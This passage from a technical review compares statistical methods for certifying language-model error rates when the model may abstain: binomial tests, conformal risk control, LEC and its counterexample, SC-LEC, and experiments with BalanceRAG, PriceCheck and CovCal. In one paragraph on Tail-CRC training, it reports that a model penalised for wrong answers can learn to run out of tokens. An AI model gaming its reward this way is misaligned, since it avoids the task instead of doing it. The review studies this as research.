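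Their full method arranges the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, then subjects, then difficulty levels. Each node has its own threshold, tested at δ divided by the number of nodes. A question goes first to its most specific node. If that node has no certificate, or its threshold rejects the question, the question moves up to a broader node. Salem and colleagues calibrate the broader nodes only on the questions left over from the narrower ones, since the leftovers tend to be harder. On random splits, without any change in the mix, the tree lowered Qwen's average error rate from 7.0% to 1.8%, but it also lowered the share of questions answered from 85% to 48%. Gemma's share fell from 29% to 8%.

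Moving up the tree weakens the promise to each group, because the bound for a broader node averages over every question that ends up there. If the hard questions have no certificate of their own, they move up and share a threshold with questions left over from other groups, and the error rate on the hard questions may be well above the target. A hospital that wants a guarantee for each group should have the model abstain when the group's own threshold rejects a question.

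The proof also has a gap. At each node, Salem and colleagues try 100 thresholds and keep the largest that passes, but they correct only for the number of nodes, not the number of thresholds. A Bonferroni correction for both would raise the minimum for five groups from 44 to 88 error-free answers per group. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order would avoid most of that increase. The missing correction may partly explain why their single-threshold baseline exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials even when the mix of questions didn't change. The exact test is valid at any sample size, although they attribute the excess to the small calibration set. Chance variation in the test sets probably accounts for some of it too.

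### Conformal risk control counts errors among all questions

In 2022, Angelopoulos, Bates and three colleagues introduced *conformal risk control*, which can bound the expected share of all questions that a system answers wrongly. An abstention counts as harmless but stays in the denominator. (The name has since spread. What Salem and colleagues call conformal risk control is the binomial test.)

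Chen and Li use the method in Tail-CRC, a system for mathematics and programming problems. The system chooses its cutoff from n graded calibration questions. It sorts the wrong answers by uncertainty score and sets the cutoff at the jth lowest score, where j is (n + 1)α rounded down. It then answers a question only if its answer's uncertainty score is strictly below the cutoff. With 300 questions and a target α of 6.5%, j is 19, so the system gives at most 18 wrong answers on the calibration set. It answers every question if the calibration set has fewer than j wrong answers, and none if j is zero.

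The proof is a counting argument. We add the new question to the n calibration questions and rank all the wrong answers by score. If the system gives a wrong answer to the new question, then fewer than j wrong calibration answers have scores as low as that answer's, so it is among the j lowest. At most j of the n + 1 questions can have wrong answers ranked that low. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint distribution, the new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The probability that the system gives a wrong answer to it is therefore at most j/(n + 1), which is at most α.

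This method needs no correction for searching over cutoffs, because loosening the cutoff can only add wrong answers. It also works with very little data, since nine calibration questions are enough for the system to start answering at a 10% target.

But the quantity it controls can be far from selective risk. The table shows Chen and Li's results for an 8-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and DAPO and Omni-MATH contain math problems. Each benchmark had its own calibration set and a target of 6.5%.

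| Benchmark | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 54.7% | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| DAPO | 39.1% | 5.9% | 13.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 18.0% | 6.5% | 26.5% |

All three results meet the target, but one in four of the answers the system gives on Omni-MATH is wrong. That result meets the target only because the system answers so few of the problems. The wrong share of all questions equals coverage times selective risk, so a system with low coverage can meet the target at almost any selective risk. A system that answered 6% of questions and got all of them wrong would also meet it.

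Chen and Li also tried to certify the error rate among submitted answers, using *Learn then Test*. Three of the 72 attempts on Omni-MATH with their main score produced a certificate, all for a target of 30%.

The bound also holds only on average over calibration sets. If no two scores are equal and the system makes enough mistakes, the true share of wrong answers at the chosen cutoff exceeds α with probability P(Bin(n, α) ≤ j − 1). For 300 questions and a 6.5% target, this probability is about 42%. A hospital that calibrates once therefore has about a 58% chance of meeting its target, though the average over many hospitals would meet it. When Chen and Li split their 600 programming problems into calibration and test halves in 2,000 different ways, the share of wrong answers at the 8,000-token limit averaged 6.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points.

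### How Tail-CRC gets its answers and scores

The rest of Tail-CRC is meant to produce more correct answers before calibration removes the doubtful ones. Under a tight token limit, models often reach the limit while still reasoning. Forcing the model to stop reasoning and answer produces many more correct answers, but also more wrong ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model on DAPO at a 4,000-token limit, correct answers rose from 7.6% to 28.6% of problems, and wrong answers from 0.4% to 10.6%.

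Chen and Li then train the model by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, running out of tokens scores better than a mistake, and a weak model can learn to run out. In their comparison, the penalty cut wrong answers from 18.9% to 10.2%, but it also cut correct ones from 41.4% to 29.4%, and the share of attempts that ran out of tokens rose from 36% to 58%.

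The method freezes the model after training and scores each answer from the probabilities of its tokens. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The score is the average of the largest 10% of surprises in the text after the reasoning ends. Summing all the surprises works badly because long correct answers accumulate more of them. In one case the sum had an AUROC of 0.11, far worse than guessing. A plain average also avoids this problem, and over 36 combinations of model, benchmark and limit, it beat the top-10% average as often as it lost. The score needs only one generated answer per question, while semantic entropy needs several.

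### LEC averages the accepted-error rate

A user who has just received an answer cares about the error rate among the answers given. Wang, Aniri and colleagues use this rate in *LEC* (2025, published at ICML 2026) but average it over calibration sets, because they consider confidence bounds such as Clopper–Pearson too conservative.

Their starting point is a piece of algebra. Let S be 1 if the system accepts a question and 0 if not, and let Z be 1 if it accepts the question and answers wrongly. For a fixed threshold, selective risk is the ratio E[Z]/E[S]. As long as the system accepts something, this ratio is at most α exactly when

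E[Z − αS] ≤ 0.

This is the *linear expectation constraint* that LEC is named after. With α = 0.10, each accepted wrong answer adds 0.9 to a total, each accepted right answer subtracts 0.1, and each abstention adds nothing. LEC chooses the largest threshold at which the total over the calibration set is −1 or less.

With k errors among m accepted answers, that condition is the same as (k + 1)/m ≤ α. In effect, LEC adds one error to the observed count and compares the resulting rate with the target. For a 10% target, ten error-free answers are enough for LEC, while the binomial test needs 29. With 50 accepted answers, LEC allows four errors and the binomial test allows one. A rule with a selective risk of exactly 10% makes four or fewer errors in 50 accepted answers 43% of the time.

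That leniency isn't a mistake in itself, because LEC has a different aim. Wang and colleagues say that if a thousand hospitals each calibrated a threshold and pooled all the answers their systems gave, at most a share α of the pool would be wrong. With α at 10%, half the hospitals could have an error rate of 15% if the other half had 5% and gave as many answers.

### A counterexample with 25 questions

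*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* shows that LEC's theorem is false. This later paper shares three authors with LEC, including LEC's first author. It describes a population in which the uncertainty score is uniform between 0 and 1 and determines whether the answer is right.

| Score | Share of questions | Answers are |
|---|---|---|
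| 0 to 0.1 | 10% | right |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 10% | wrong |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 40% | right |
| 0.6 to 1 | 40% | wrong |

The target error rate is 20%, and the 25 calibration questions can be distributed over the four bands in 3,276 ways. The paper adds up the exact results for all of them. LEC finds a threshold 46% of the time, and the error rate among the accepted answers, averaged over calibration sets, is 20.8%. A simulation with 500,000 calibration sets matches these figures.

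To see how the excess arises, suppose the four bands of a calibration set contain 2, 1, 12 and 10 questions. The second band contains 2.5 questions on average, so this sample has too few early errors. After the first three bands, the system has accepted 15 answers with one error. LEC allows one more error, since (2 + 1)/16 is below 20%, so it moves the threshold to the first wrong answer in the last band, at a score of about 0.64. In the population, 21.4% of the answers up to that score are wrong. The search tends to pick thresholds at which the calibration set happens to have a lower error rate than the population, so the error rate on new questions tends to be higher than in the calibration set.

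LEC's proof assumes the new question is still interchangeable with the calibration questions after the threshold has been fitted to their labels. Conformal risk control avoids this problem with a counting argument that works because loosening the threshold can only add errors. LEC's running total can rise or fall as the threshold loosens, so that argument doesn't apply.

An excess of 0.8 percentage points is small, and the algebra behind the linear constraint is still correct. But the published formula can produce a higher error rate than the published algorithm. Read literally, the formula sets the threshold at the next observed score *after* the last one that passes, which raises the average error rate in the same example to 25%.

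### Measuring the gap, and a repair

In *Conformal risk control for non-monotonic losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) had already studied how to control risks that can rise or fall with the threshold. He compares the real threshold with an imaginary one, fitted to the calibration questions and the new question together. The imaginary threshold treats all n + 1 questions alike, so its expected loss is no higher on the new question than on the others. If leaving out one question hardly changes the threshold, the rule is *stable*, and the real threshold has nearly the same expected loss as the imaginary one.

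In the counterexample, the imaginary threshold has an average running total of −0.0227 per question. Leaving the new question out raises this average by 0.0248, to 0.0021 per question asked, and dividing by the coverage of 26% gives the excess of 0.8 points. That division makes stability bounds weak at low coverage. If the system answers a quarter of its questions, a possible loss of 0.01 per question becomes four percentage points of accepted-error rate. According to the SC-LEC paper, Angelopoulos also explores estimating the stability by resampling the data, but without a general finite-sample guarantee for the estimate.

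SC-LEC (Stability-Compensated Linear Expectation Control) repairs LEC by making the reserve large enough. It first uses separate labelled data to certify an *anchor*, a threshold whose selective risk is below α. The margin η is the anchor's coverage multiplied by the gap between α and its selective risk. On the final calibration set, the search is limited to the anchor and at most h observed scores beyond it, and it selects the largest that passes.

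In the less conservative of SC-LEC's two versions, the reason is simple. By symmetry, a new question falls among the extra scores with probability at most h/(n + 1), and accepting it adds at most 1 − α to the expected total, even if every such answer is wrong. The anchor's margin therefore pays for the extra answers if

(1 − α)h ≤ (n + 1)η,

apart from a small adjustment for the chance that the anchor fails on the calibration set. For the CommonsenseQA model mentioned above, one split gave a margin of about 0.081 with 2,738 calibration questions and a 20% target, so h was 275. These are the extra answers of which 23% were wrong.

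SC-LEC controls the error rate only on average, yet it usually answers fewer questions than the binomial test. The paper compared it with the Bonferroni version of *Learn then Test* in 60 combinations of benchmark, model and target. *Learn then Test* retained more answers in 51, the same number in three and fewer in six. With the CommonsenseQA model and the 20% target, SC-LEC retained 78% of answers, while *Learn then Test* retained 99.9% with an error rate of 16%, using the same total number of labels. The binomial test uses all the labels to check the threshold that will be deployed, whereas SC-LEC uses many of them for the anchor and then allows for the worst case beyond it. For a hospital that calibrates once, the binomial test gives a stronger guarantee and usually retains more answers.

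Still, neither kind of guarantee implies the other. The SC-LEC paper has an example that also works for the binomial test. Suppose the target is 20% and a system is wrong 40% of the time, whatever its score. With 20 accepted answers, the system passes the test only if all 20 are correct, which happens about once in 27,000 calibrations. The chance of a false certificate is therefore tiny, as promised. But the system answers questions only after a false certificate, so 40% of all the answers it ever gives are wrong, twice what the averaged guarantee allows.

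### A guarantee that holds only in the limit

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* uses LEC's running total but requires it to be low enough at every stricter threshold too. It proves that the averaged accepted-error rate is at most α in the limit as the calibration set grows, provided coverage doesn't shrink to zero. The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular number of questions.

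In the paper's experiments, with a target error rate of 15%, the new rule exceeded the target in 7% to 14% of random splits, compared with 1% to 3% for Clopper–Pearson and 18% to 27% for LEC. LEC's higher figure is plausible even though its average error rate was just under 15%, since a rule designed to control the average should often exceed the target in individual splits. The new rule accepted about seven percentage points more of the questions than Clopper–Pearson and three fewer than LEC.

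The figures for the new rule are hard to trust, though, because the code probably differed from the description. Like COIN's stated formula, the printed rule would stop at the first answer unless several scores tie, because it requires a running total of about −0.85 and one right answer brings the total only to −0.15. Without the requirement on stricter thresholds, the rule should behave almost exactly like LEC, which requires −1 instead of −0.85, yet the paper reports that this version exceeds the target at rates of 65% and 72% on the two benchmarks.

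### Selecting answers from a batch

Sometimes all the questions are available at once. For example, a laboratory may want a model to label 10,000 records, keep the labels that are probably right, and send the rest to experts. *Conformal selection*, by Jin and Candès (2023), suits this case. It controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of wrong answers among those selected from the batch, counting the share as zero if nothing is selected. Conformal Alignment, by Gui and colleagues (2024), applies the same kind of test to language model outputs, and COIN compares its method with it.

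Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Selective Labeling with Provable Statistical Guarantees*, explain how such a method works and make it less conservative. Each new answer has its own null hypothesis, that this answer is wrong. Its p-value comes from its rank among the n₀ calibration answers that are known to be wrong:

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers with lower scores) / (n₀ + 1).

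If the new answer is also wrong, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the wrong answers' scores, so small p-values are rare. Huang and colleagues break ties between scores at random.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then determines how many of the m new answers to accept. It sorts their p-values and accepts the answers with the j smallest, where j is the largest number for which the jth p-value is at most the threshold αj/m. Suppose 19 of 99 calibration answers were wrong, the batch has 100 new answers and α is 0.10. A new answer that scores lower than all 19 wrong ones has p = 1/20 = 0.05, and the procedure needs at least 50 such answers to accept any of them. This is stricter than necessary, because the procedure allows for a batch in which every answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues estimate the share of wrong answers as (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1), here 20%, and raise the threshold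 fivefold to match, so that ten such answers are enough. They prove that the false discovery rate stays below α with this estimate if the questions are independent draws from one population.

With this correction, the condition for accepting j answers simplifies to

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α × j/m,

where k is the number of wrong calibration answers with scores below the jth new one. LEC's condition is almost the same, except that LEC uses the share of *calibration* questions accepted where this one uses j/m, the share of the new batch. So a method very close to LEC does have a valid finite-sample proof, but for a different quantity.

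The false discovery rate gives every batch equal weight, however many answers it contains. If one batch yields a single accepted answer, which is wrong, and another yields 99 right ones, the average false share is 50%, although only 1% of the answers are wrong. LEC also calls its target a false discovery rate, but means the error rate over all accepted answers pooled together, which is 1% in this example.

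In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model labelled 64% of a set of logic puzzles with a false discovery rate of 9.85%. They note that a single run can exceed the target. The method also needs the whole batch before it can accept any answer, and whether it accepts one answer depends on the scores of the others. The laboratory can still use the method, but it won't work for a hospital whose staff ask questions one at a time.

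### The guarantees side by side

The averaged guarantees make most sense for users who calibrate many times and care about the total, such as a company that recalibrates every week for hundreds of clients. A hospital that sets one threshold and uses it for a year depends on the single calibration set it drew, and the binomial certificate is the only guarantee in the table that limits the chance that the hospital's threshold is unsafe.

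| Guarantee | What it keeps at or below α | Averaged over | Assumptions | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial certificate | Selective risk of the certified rule, with probability at least 1 − δ | New questions | Independent draws from one population | Up to a share δ of calibration sets certify an unsafe rule; a group within the population may fare much worse |
| Conformal risk control | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Calibration sets and new questions | Exchangeable questions | Most of the answers given may be wrong if coverage is low |
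| LEC | Error rate among accepted answers | Calibration sets and new questions | Exchangeable questions | The theorem is false: 20.8% against a target of 20% |
| SC-LEC | Error rate among accepted answers, with probability at least 1 − δ over the anchor data | Final calibration sets and new questions | Independent draws, ties broken at random | The threshold actually chosen may be unsafe; coverage is often low |
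| Asymptotic calibration | Error rate among accepted answers, in the limit | Calibration sets and new questions | Independent draws, coverage that stays above zero | No promise for any particular sample size |
| Conformal selection | Expected share of wrong answers in the selected part of a batch | Calibration sets and batches | Independent draws, whole batch available | A single batch may exceed the target |

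## What have tests on real systems shown?

The proof guarantees that the test is valid when its assumptions hold. It doesn't show how many questions a certified system will still answer, or whether the software chooses its threshold in a way the proof covers. Experiments can help with both. Three of the main experiments test COIN (Wang and colleagues), BalanceRAG (Jia and colleagues) and PriceCheck (Lee and colleagues). A fourth, in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026), tests CovCal, which uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to help decide whether to trust a mathematics answer.

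All four studies randomly split questions with known answers into a calibration part and a test part. They use the calibration part to choose a rule, then count how many test questions the system answers and how many of those answers are wrong. They repeat this with new splits.

| System | Models that answer | Labelled data | Splits | Target α | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIN | Five, with 3 to 14 billion parameters | 10,956 questions from CommonsenseQA and 2,000 from TriviaQA | 100 random halves | Several, such as 15% | 0.05 |
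| BalanceRAG | Eight, with 3 to 14 billion parameters | TriviaQA, SQuAD v2 and Natural Questions, with 1,196 to 6,510 questions per model and dataset | 100 random halves | 10% to 23% | 0.1 |
| PriceCheck | Five versions of one 8-billion-parameter model | 2,326 answers to problems from MATH-500 | 15 | 0.5% to 2% | 0.05 |
| CovCal | One, with 7 billion parameters | 378 problems from MATH-500 | 20 | 15% | 0.05 |

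### How often should a sound method miss?

A method *misses* on a split if its error rate on the test questions is above the target. Some misses happen only because the test set is unlucky, so even a sound method can miss on more than a fraction δ of splits.

Suppose δ = 0.05 and a method loosens its threshold until the Clopper–Pearson bound reaches the target. The observed error rate on the calibration half is then about 1.645 standard errors below the target, and the selective risk R exceeds the target with probability 5%. But the test half has a sampling error of its own, just as large. The difference between the two halves therefore has a standard error √2 times as big, and the chance of a miss is

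P(Z > 1.645/√2) ≈ 12%,

where Z has a standard normal distribution. So 12 misses in 100 equal splits would be no sign of trouble, while five would suggest that the method is more cautious than it needs to be. With a tenth of the data for calibration and the rest for testing, the expected share of misses falls to about 6%, because the large test part measures R more precisely.

COIN's results are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues plot the mean test error over 100 splits, with a band of one standard deviation. The mean stays below the target for all five models on both text benchmarks, even when only a tenth of the data is used for calibration. This is reassuring, but a mean below the target is all that an averaged guarantee requires. In the comparison described earlier, LEC's mean error was also below the target, although its error exceeded the target on many individual splits.

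Wang and colleagues also tested five models that answer questions about images, using the MMVet benchmark. It has only 218 questions, so each test half has at most 109. The mean error rate again stayed below the target, but individual splits varied much more. They reasonably attribute the occasional misses to the small sample, but with so few questions the experiment could hardly have detected a faulty method.

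All the splits reuse one pool of questions, so running more of them doesn't show how well that pool represents a larger population. If COIN's 2,000 TriviaQA questions happen to be easier than the population they came from, all 100 calibration sets and all 100 test sets will tend to be too easy. A hundred hospitals that each collected their own questions would not share this sampling error. Repeated splits show only how a method behaves if the pool itself is the population.

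### Same scores, different tests

Despite these limits, split experiments can expose a bad way of choosing thresholds. Jia and colleagues ran four procedures on 500 splits, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a target of 10%. The procedures in the last three rows of the table use the same answers and uncertainty scores, and differ only in how they choose the pair of thresholds.

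| Procedure | Mean error among accepted answers | Coverage | Splits that missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RAG, which decides when to retrieve but never abstains | 15.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Largest coverage with an observed error rate below 10% | 10.2% | 81.2% | 59.8% |
| BalanceRAG | 8.9% | 71.8% | 5.8% |
| Bonferroni | 7.8% | 51.9% | 0% |

The second procedure leaves no margin for sampling error, so we would expect it to miss its target about half the time. It misses more often than that because it searches many pairs for one with a good record. BalanceRAG gives up about nine percentage points of coverage and misses its target on 5.8% of splits. At targets of 11% and 12%, it misses on 4.6% and 4.4%.

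Those figures are lower than they need to be. BalanceRAG runs its formal tests on 60% of the calibration half, and with δ = 0.1 a method that used all of δ would miss on about 16% of such splits. BalanceRAG probably misses less often because it tests pairs far from its starting point with only a fraction of δ. Jia and colleagues also show the spread of test errors on TriviaQA for two 3-billion-parameter models, and fewer than 10% of the 100 splits missed at any target.

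PriceCheck offers a similar comparison at a much stricter target of 0.5%. With the Bonferroni correction, only five of the 15 splits produced a certificate, and none of those five certified rules exceeded the target on the test answers. Without a correction, every split produced a certificate, but some of the chosen rules exceeded the target. Some rules chosen only because their observed error rate was at or below 0.5% also exceeded it.

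One of the splits shows how this can happen. A rule that PriceCheck calls an adaptive vote has a model solve the problem afresh until either two new answers agree with the proposed one or three disagree. The system serves the proposed answer if two agree first. Over the whole pool, the rule accepts 1,857 answers, of which 10 are wrong. The published figures imply that all ten wrong answers landed in the test half of this split. The calibration half then had about 911 accepted answers and no errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.01 at a target of 0.5%. An uncorrected test would certify the rule, although its error rate on the test half was 1.06%, about twice the target. The corrected test requires a p-value of at most 0.05/23, or about 0.002, so it would not certify the rule.

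The five certificates at 0.5% depend on sample size as much as on accuracy. With 23 rules, a certificate at 0.5% requires at least 1,224 accepted answers without an error. Ten of the splits divide the problems in half, which leaves at most 1,169 calibration answers, so even a perfect rule that accepted everything would fail. The other five splits hold out one model's answers and calibrate on those of the other four, about 1,860 in total. The strictest rule, which requires four fresh solutions to agree with the answer, accepts about 70% of them and makes no errors anywhere in the pool. But in these five splits the calibration and test sets share the same problems, so the results don't show how the rule would do on new problems.

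### How much do fifteen clean splits prove?

PriceCheck's main result is for a target error rate of 1.5%. In the pool, 99 answers (4.3%) are wrong, so the system has to abstain on some questions to reach the target. It got a certificate on all 15 splits and served 76.1% of the test answers on average. The test error averaged about 0.4% and was 1.06% on the worst split.

No misses in 15 splits is weak evidence that the failure probability is at most 5%. Even if the splits were independent, a method that missed 18% of the time would have a 5% chance of no misses in 15 splits. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% would take 59 independent splits without a miss.

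These splits are far from independent. On seven of the ten splits that divide the problems, Lee and colleagues selected a rule that requires three fresh solutions to agree with the answer. That rule accepts only three wrong answers in the entire pool. The reported coverage and error rates imply that the test half contained all three on four of these splits and none on the other three. Because the three wrong answers always fall in the same half, they are almost certainly answers to the same problem by different versions of the model. The seven test results therefore mostly reflect which half that one problem fell into.

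Lee and colleagues also designed their 23 rules knowing how such rules perform on this pool, which could make the results look better than they should. To allow for this, they ran a stricter experiment 20 times. They divided the problems into thirds, chose a family of rules from 87 candidates on the first third, tested it on the second and measured the error on the last. They certified a rule at 1.5% in only ten of the 20 runs. Coverage averaged 76.3% in those ten, or 38.2% with the failures counted as zero. A comparison system based on a trained reward model got eight certificates, and its average coverage was 25.7%.

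The drop from 15 out of 15 to ten out of 20 is partly due to sample size. The second third had about 694 answers on average. A rule that accepted 70% of them would accept about 486, and with 16 rules in the family it would pass at a 1.5% target if none of those 486 were wrong but fail if one was. Lee and colleagues chose 1.5% as their main target because it was the strictest level at which half of these repeats gave a certificate. At 1%, five of the 20 did, and at 0.5%, none did.

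Across all targets and both methods for choosing among certified rules, the repeats produced 56 certified choices. Nine of these (16%) missed their targets on the last third of the problems. But the test sets were small, and only two of the misses were statistically significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about three. These results are consistent with a valid test, though the repeats overlap, which limits the strength of this evidence.

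### Same test, different scores

PriceCheck's other experiments keep the test fixed and change the score. Lee and colleagues took several ways of scoring a mathematics answer and tested each at 24 thresholds with the same corrected binomial test. The table shows average coverage over the 15 splits, counting splits with no certificate as zero. The *judge* is a language model that assesses whether the answer is right, and a *reward model* is trained to grade either each step or the finished solution.

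| Score | AUROC | Target 0.75% | Target 1% | Target 1.5% | Target 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceCheck's 23 rules | – | 57.0% | 72.1% | 76.1% | 78.9% |
| Judge | 0.92 | 20.1% | 61.1% | 71.9% | 80.8% |
| Reward model for steps | 0.89 | 3.9% | 32.1% | 66.6% | 74.2% |
| Math-Shepherd, an older step grader | 0.81 | 0% | 0% | 7.6% | 23.8% |
| Reward model for finished solutions | 0.81 | 0% | 0% | 7.7% | 34.9% |
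| Log-probability of the solution | 0.71 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A poor score reduces coverage but doesn't affect validity, and the gaps in coverage between scores widen as the target gets stricter. The judge has slightly better coverage than PriceCheck at the 2% target, but only about a third of PriceCheck's coverage at 0.75%. A strict target allows almost no errors among the accepted answers, so coverage depends on whether any wrong answers have scores near the very top. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, so it may not reflect this. The two graders with an AUROC of 0.81 have quite different coverage at the 2% target.

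PriceCheck's advantage comes partly from using more computation. The selected rules generate about 15,000 tokens of fresh solutions per answer, whereas the judge writes at most about 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A simpler method also comes close. It generates a fixed number of fresh solutions and scores each answer by the share that agree with it. With three solutions, it uses slightly more tokens than PriceCheck and has a coverage of 72.2% at the 1.5% target. With 16, it reaches 76.2% but uses almost six times as many tokens as PriceCheck. So most of the benefit seems to come from solving the problem again, and PriceCheck's stopping rules mainly reduce the number of tokens this takes.

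Jia and colleagues compared five uncertainty scores on TriviaQA. At a target error rate of 10%, coverage ranged from 70% with the entropy of the model's token probabilities to 84% with semantic entropy, and the test error stayed near the target with all five. Semantic entropy had the best coverage even though two of the other scores had a higher AUROC, both with and without retrieval. At 18%, the target was loose enough that coverage exceeded 99.9% with every score.

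### Correct answers kept, and how to count them

Studies often compare methods by *power*, the share of correct answers a method keeps. Wang and colleagues report higher power for COIN than for Conformal Alignment, the batch method that controls the false discovery rate. On CommonsenseQA with a 15% target, COIN kept 85% of a 14-billion-parameter model's correct answers, while Conformal Alignment kept 49%. On TriviaQA, the gap reached 40 percentage points at a 19% target.

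These figures depend on the scoring rule, which counts a trial as zero if it misses the target. In the calculation of misses, with a target of 25% and equal halves, a threshold set by the Clopper–Pearson bound misses about 12% of the time, and one set by Hoeffding's inequality about 2%. The rule therefore lowers the score of the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound by about ten points more. This accounts for most of the 13-point gap that made the Hoeffding version look better on CommonsenseQA, and the rest is small enough to be chance in 100 trials.

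The same rule could lower the score of Conformal Alignment even more, because that method guarantees only that the *average* error over batches is below the target. A method whose average error equalled the target would exceed it in about half of the trials. Even if it kept nearly all the correct answers in every trial, it would score just under 50%. Conformal Alignment scored 49% in the example above, and 48% with a 13-billion-parameter model at a 25% target. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to its selection procedure, which they say rejects many correct answers. They plot test errors for COIN but not for Conformal Alignment, so it isn't clear which explanation is right. Until someone publishes the unpenalised figures, I would not rely much on the size of COIN's advantage.

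BalanceRAG compares its method with alternatives by counting the correct answers each accepts. One alternative never retrieves documents, and another always does. A third, the stage-wise method, first certifies a threshold for answers without retrieval at level δ/2, then certifies one for answering the remaining questions with retrieval, also at level δ/2. The table gives the average number of correct test answers each method accepted with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. A dash means the method found no acceptable threshold.

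| Dataset and target | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Stage-wise | BalanceRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 11% | 988 | 1,390 | 1,028 | 1,643 |
| SQuAD v2, 11% | – | 1,546 | – | 1,484 |
| Natural Questions, 15% | – | 489 | – | 447 |

The stage-wise method fails on the last two datasets because it requires the answers without retrieval to meet the target by themselves. BalanceRAG applies the target only to the whole set of accepted answers, so accurate answers from one route can make up for less accurate ones from the other.

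On TriviaQA, BalanceRAG usually kept the most correct answers, but on SQuAD v2 and Natural Questions, always retrieving kept more in nearly every case. Retrieval helps so much on those two datasets that the model's unaided answers add little. For this model, it cuts the overall error rate from 31% to 18% on SQuAD v2, but only from 28% to 21% on TriviaQA. BalanceRAG also has fewer questions left for its formal tests because it uses some to find a starting pair, which the single-route systems don't need. On TriviaQA, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 10% target, BalanceRAG certified nothing, although always retrieving kept 2,505 correct answers. A starting pair that failed its formal test would explain this.

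BalanceRAG does retrieve less often. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a 15% target on TriviaQA, it used retrieved documents for 36% of questions. When Jia and colleagues also required the system to retrieve for at most 20% of questions, the share fell to 17% and the system lost only 46 of its 2,738 correct answers. The same limit reduced coverage more with a weaker model, from 77% to 66%. The reported savings in tokens and memory don't include the computation for the uncertainty scores, which by default takes 20 sampled answers for each route, so an operator who has to generate those samples may save much less.

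### A certificate that needs more proofs

CovCal shows what happens when a good signal is rare. For each problem, a language model writes 32 solutions, and the software groups those with the same final answer. For each of the four most common answers, a second model, the *formalizer*, translates the problem and that answer into a formal statement in Lean. An automatic search then looks for a proof of each statement, and Lean checks any proof it finds.

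A proof does not guarantee that the answer is correct, because the translation into Lean may be wrong. One problem asks for the side length of a triangle drawn inside a parabola. The correct answer, 16√3, appeared in 88% of the solutions, but its translation failed. For the wrong answer 16, which appeared in 3%, the formalizer wrote "16 = 16", and Lean accepted a proof. Bourigault and colleagues checked 45 examples by hand and estimated that only about 43% of the proved statements captured the original problem.

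CovCal therefore measures how common the proved answer is. The proved answer was right on 98% of the 85 problems where it led the most common unproved rival by at least half of the 32 solutions, and on one problem out of ten where it trailed the rival. CovCal's acceptance rule sets a minimum for this lead and for two measures of how many of the solutions Lean could process. Each minimum has five possible values, so there are 125 rules to test.

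With a 7-billion-parameter general coding model as the formalizer, the Bonferroni version certified nothing on any of the 20 splits. Each rule has to pass at 0.05/125 = 0.0004, which for a 15% target takes at least 49 accepted answers even if none is wrong. Lean proved an answer to only 28% of problems, or about 42 of the 151 in the calibration set, which is fewer than 49. On one split, the loosest rule accepted 35 answers with one error. A single test at δ = 0.05 would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 13%, below the target, but the correction for 125 rules raises it to 25.7%.

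Bourigault and colleagues also tried choosing one rule on a separate set of 76 problems and testing it once. This needs only 19 accepted answers without an error, or 30 with one, and it gave a certificate on 12 of the 20 splits. On those 12, CovCal answered about 21% of the test problems, and 93% of its answers were right. The 95% upper bound on the error rate, computed from the test answers, averaged 19%, above the 15% target. The test sets were too small to confirm the certificates, because with only about 32 accepted answers the margin is wide even when few of them are wrong. For the same reason, the high bound isn't evidence that the certificates were false.

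Replacing the formalizer changed the results far more than replacing the statistical method. With an 8-billion-parameter formalizer trained to write Lean proofs, the share of problems with a proof rose from 28% to 79%, and the Bonferroni version produced a certificate on 17 of 20 splits. It accepted about 48% of the test problems, and 98% of those answers were right. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family led to proofs for only 64% of problems and certificates on only 13 splits. It wrote valid Lean statements about as often, but the fixed proof search could prove fewer of them.

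Lean was not needed to get the error rate below the 15% target. A simple vote, which always gave the most common of the 32 answers, was right on 91% of problems, and the upper bound on its error rate averaged 13.8% on the test problems. A rule that abstained when the model's confidence was low, also without Lean, answered 89% of problems with 97% accuracy. Bourigault and colleagues acknowledge that the simple vote is strong and present their work as a study of when formal proofs can be trusted. For an operator who just wants a certified system at this target, the vote looks like the better choice.

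### Benchmarks are easier to certify than traffic

Several of the reported coverage figures come from error targets so loose that the system hardly has to choose which answers to give. In BalanceRAG's experiments, retrieval alone brings one model's error rate on SQuAD v2 down to 9%, already below the lowest target of 10%. At an 18% target on TriviaQA, the systems built on six of the eight models answered more than 99% of the questions. A low test error in these cases reflects the model's accuracy and gives little evidence about the threshold. PriceCheck is a harder test because 4.3% of the answers are wrong and the target is 1.5%.

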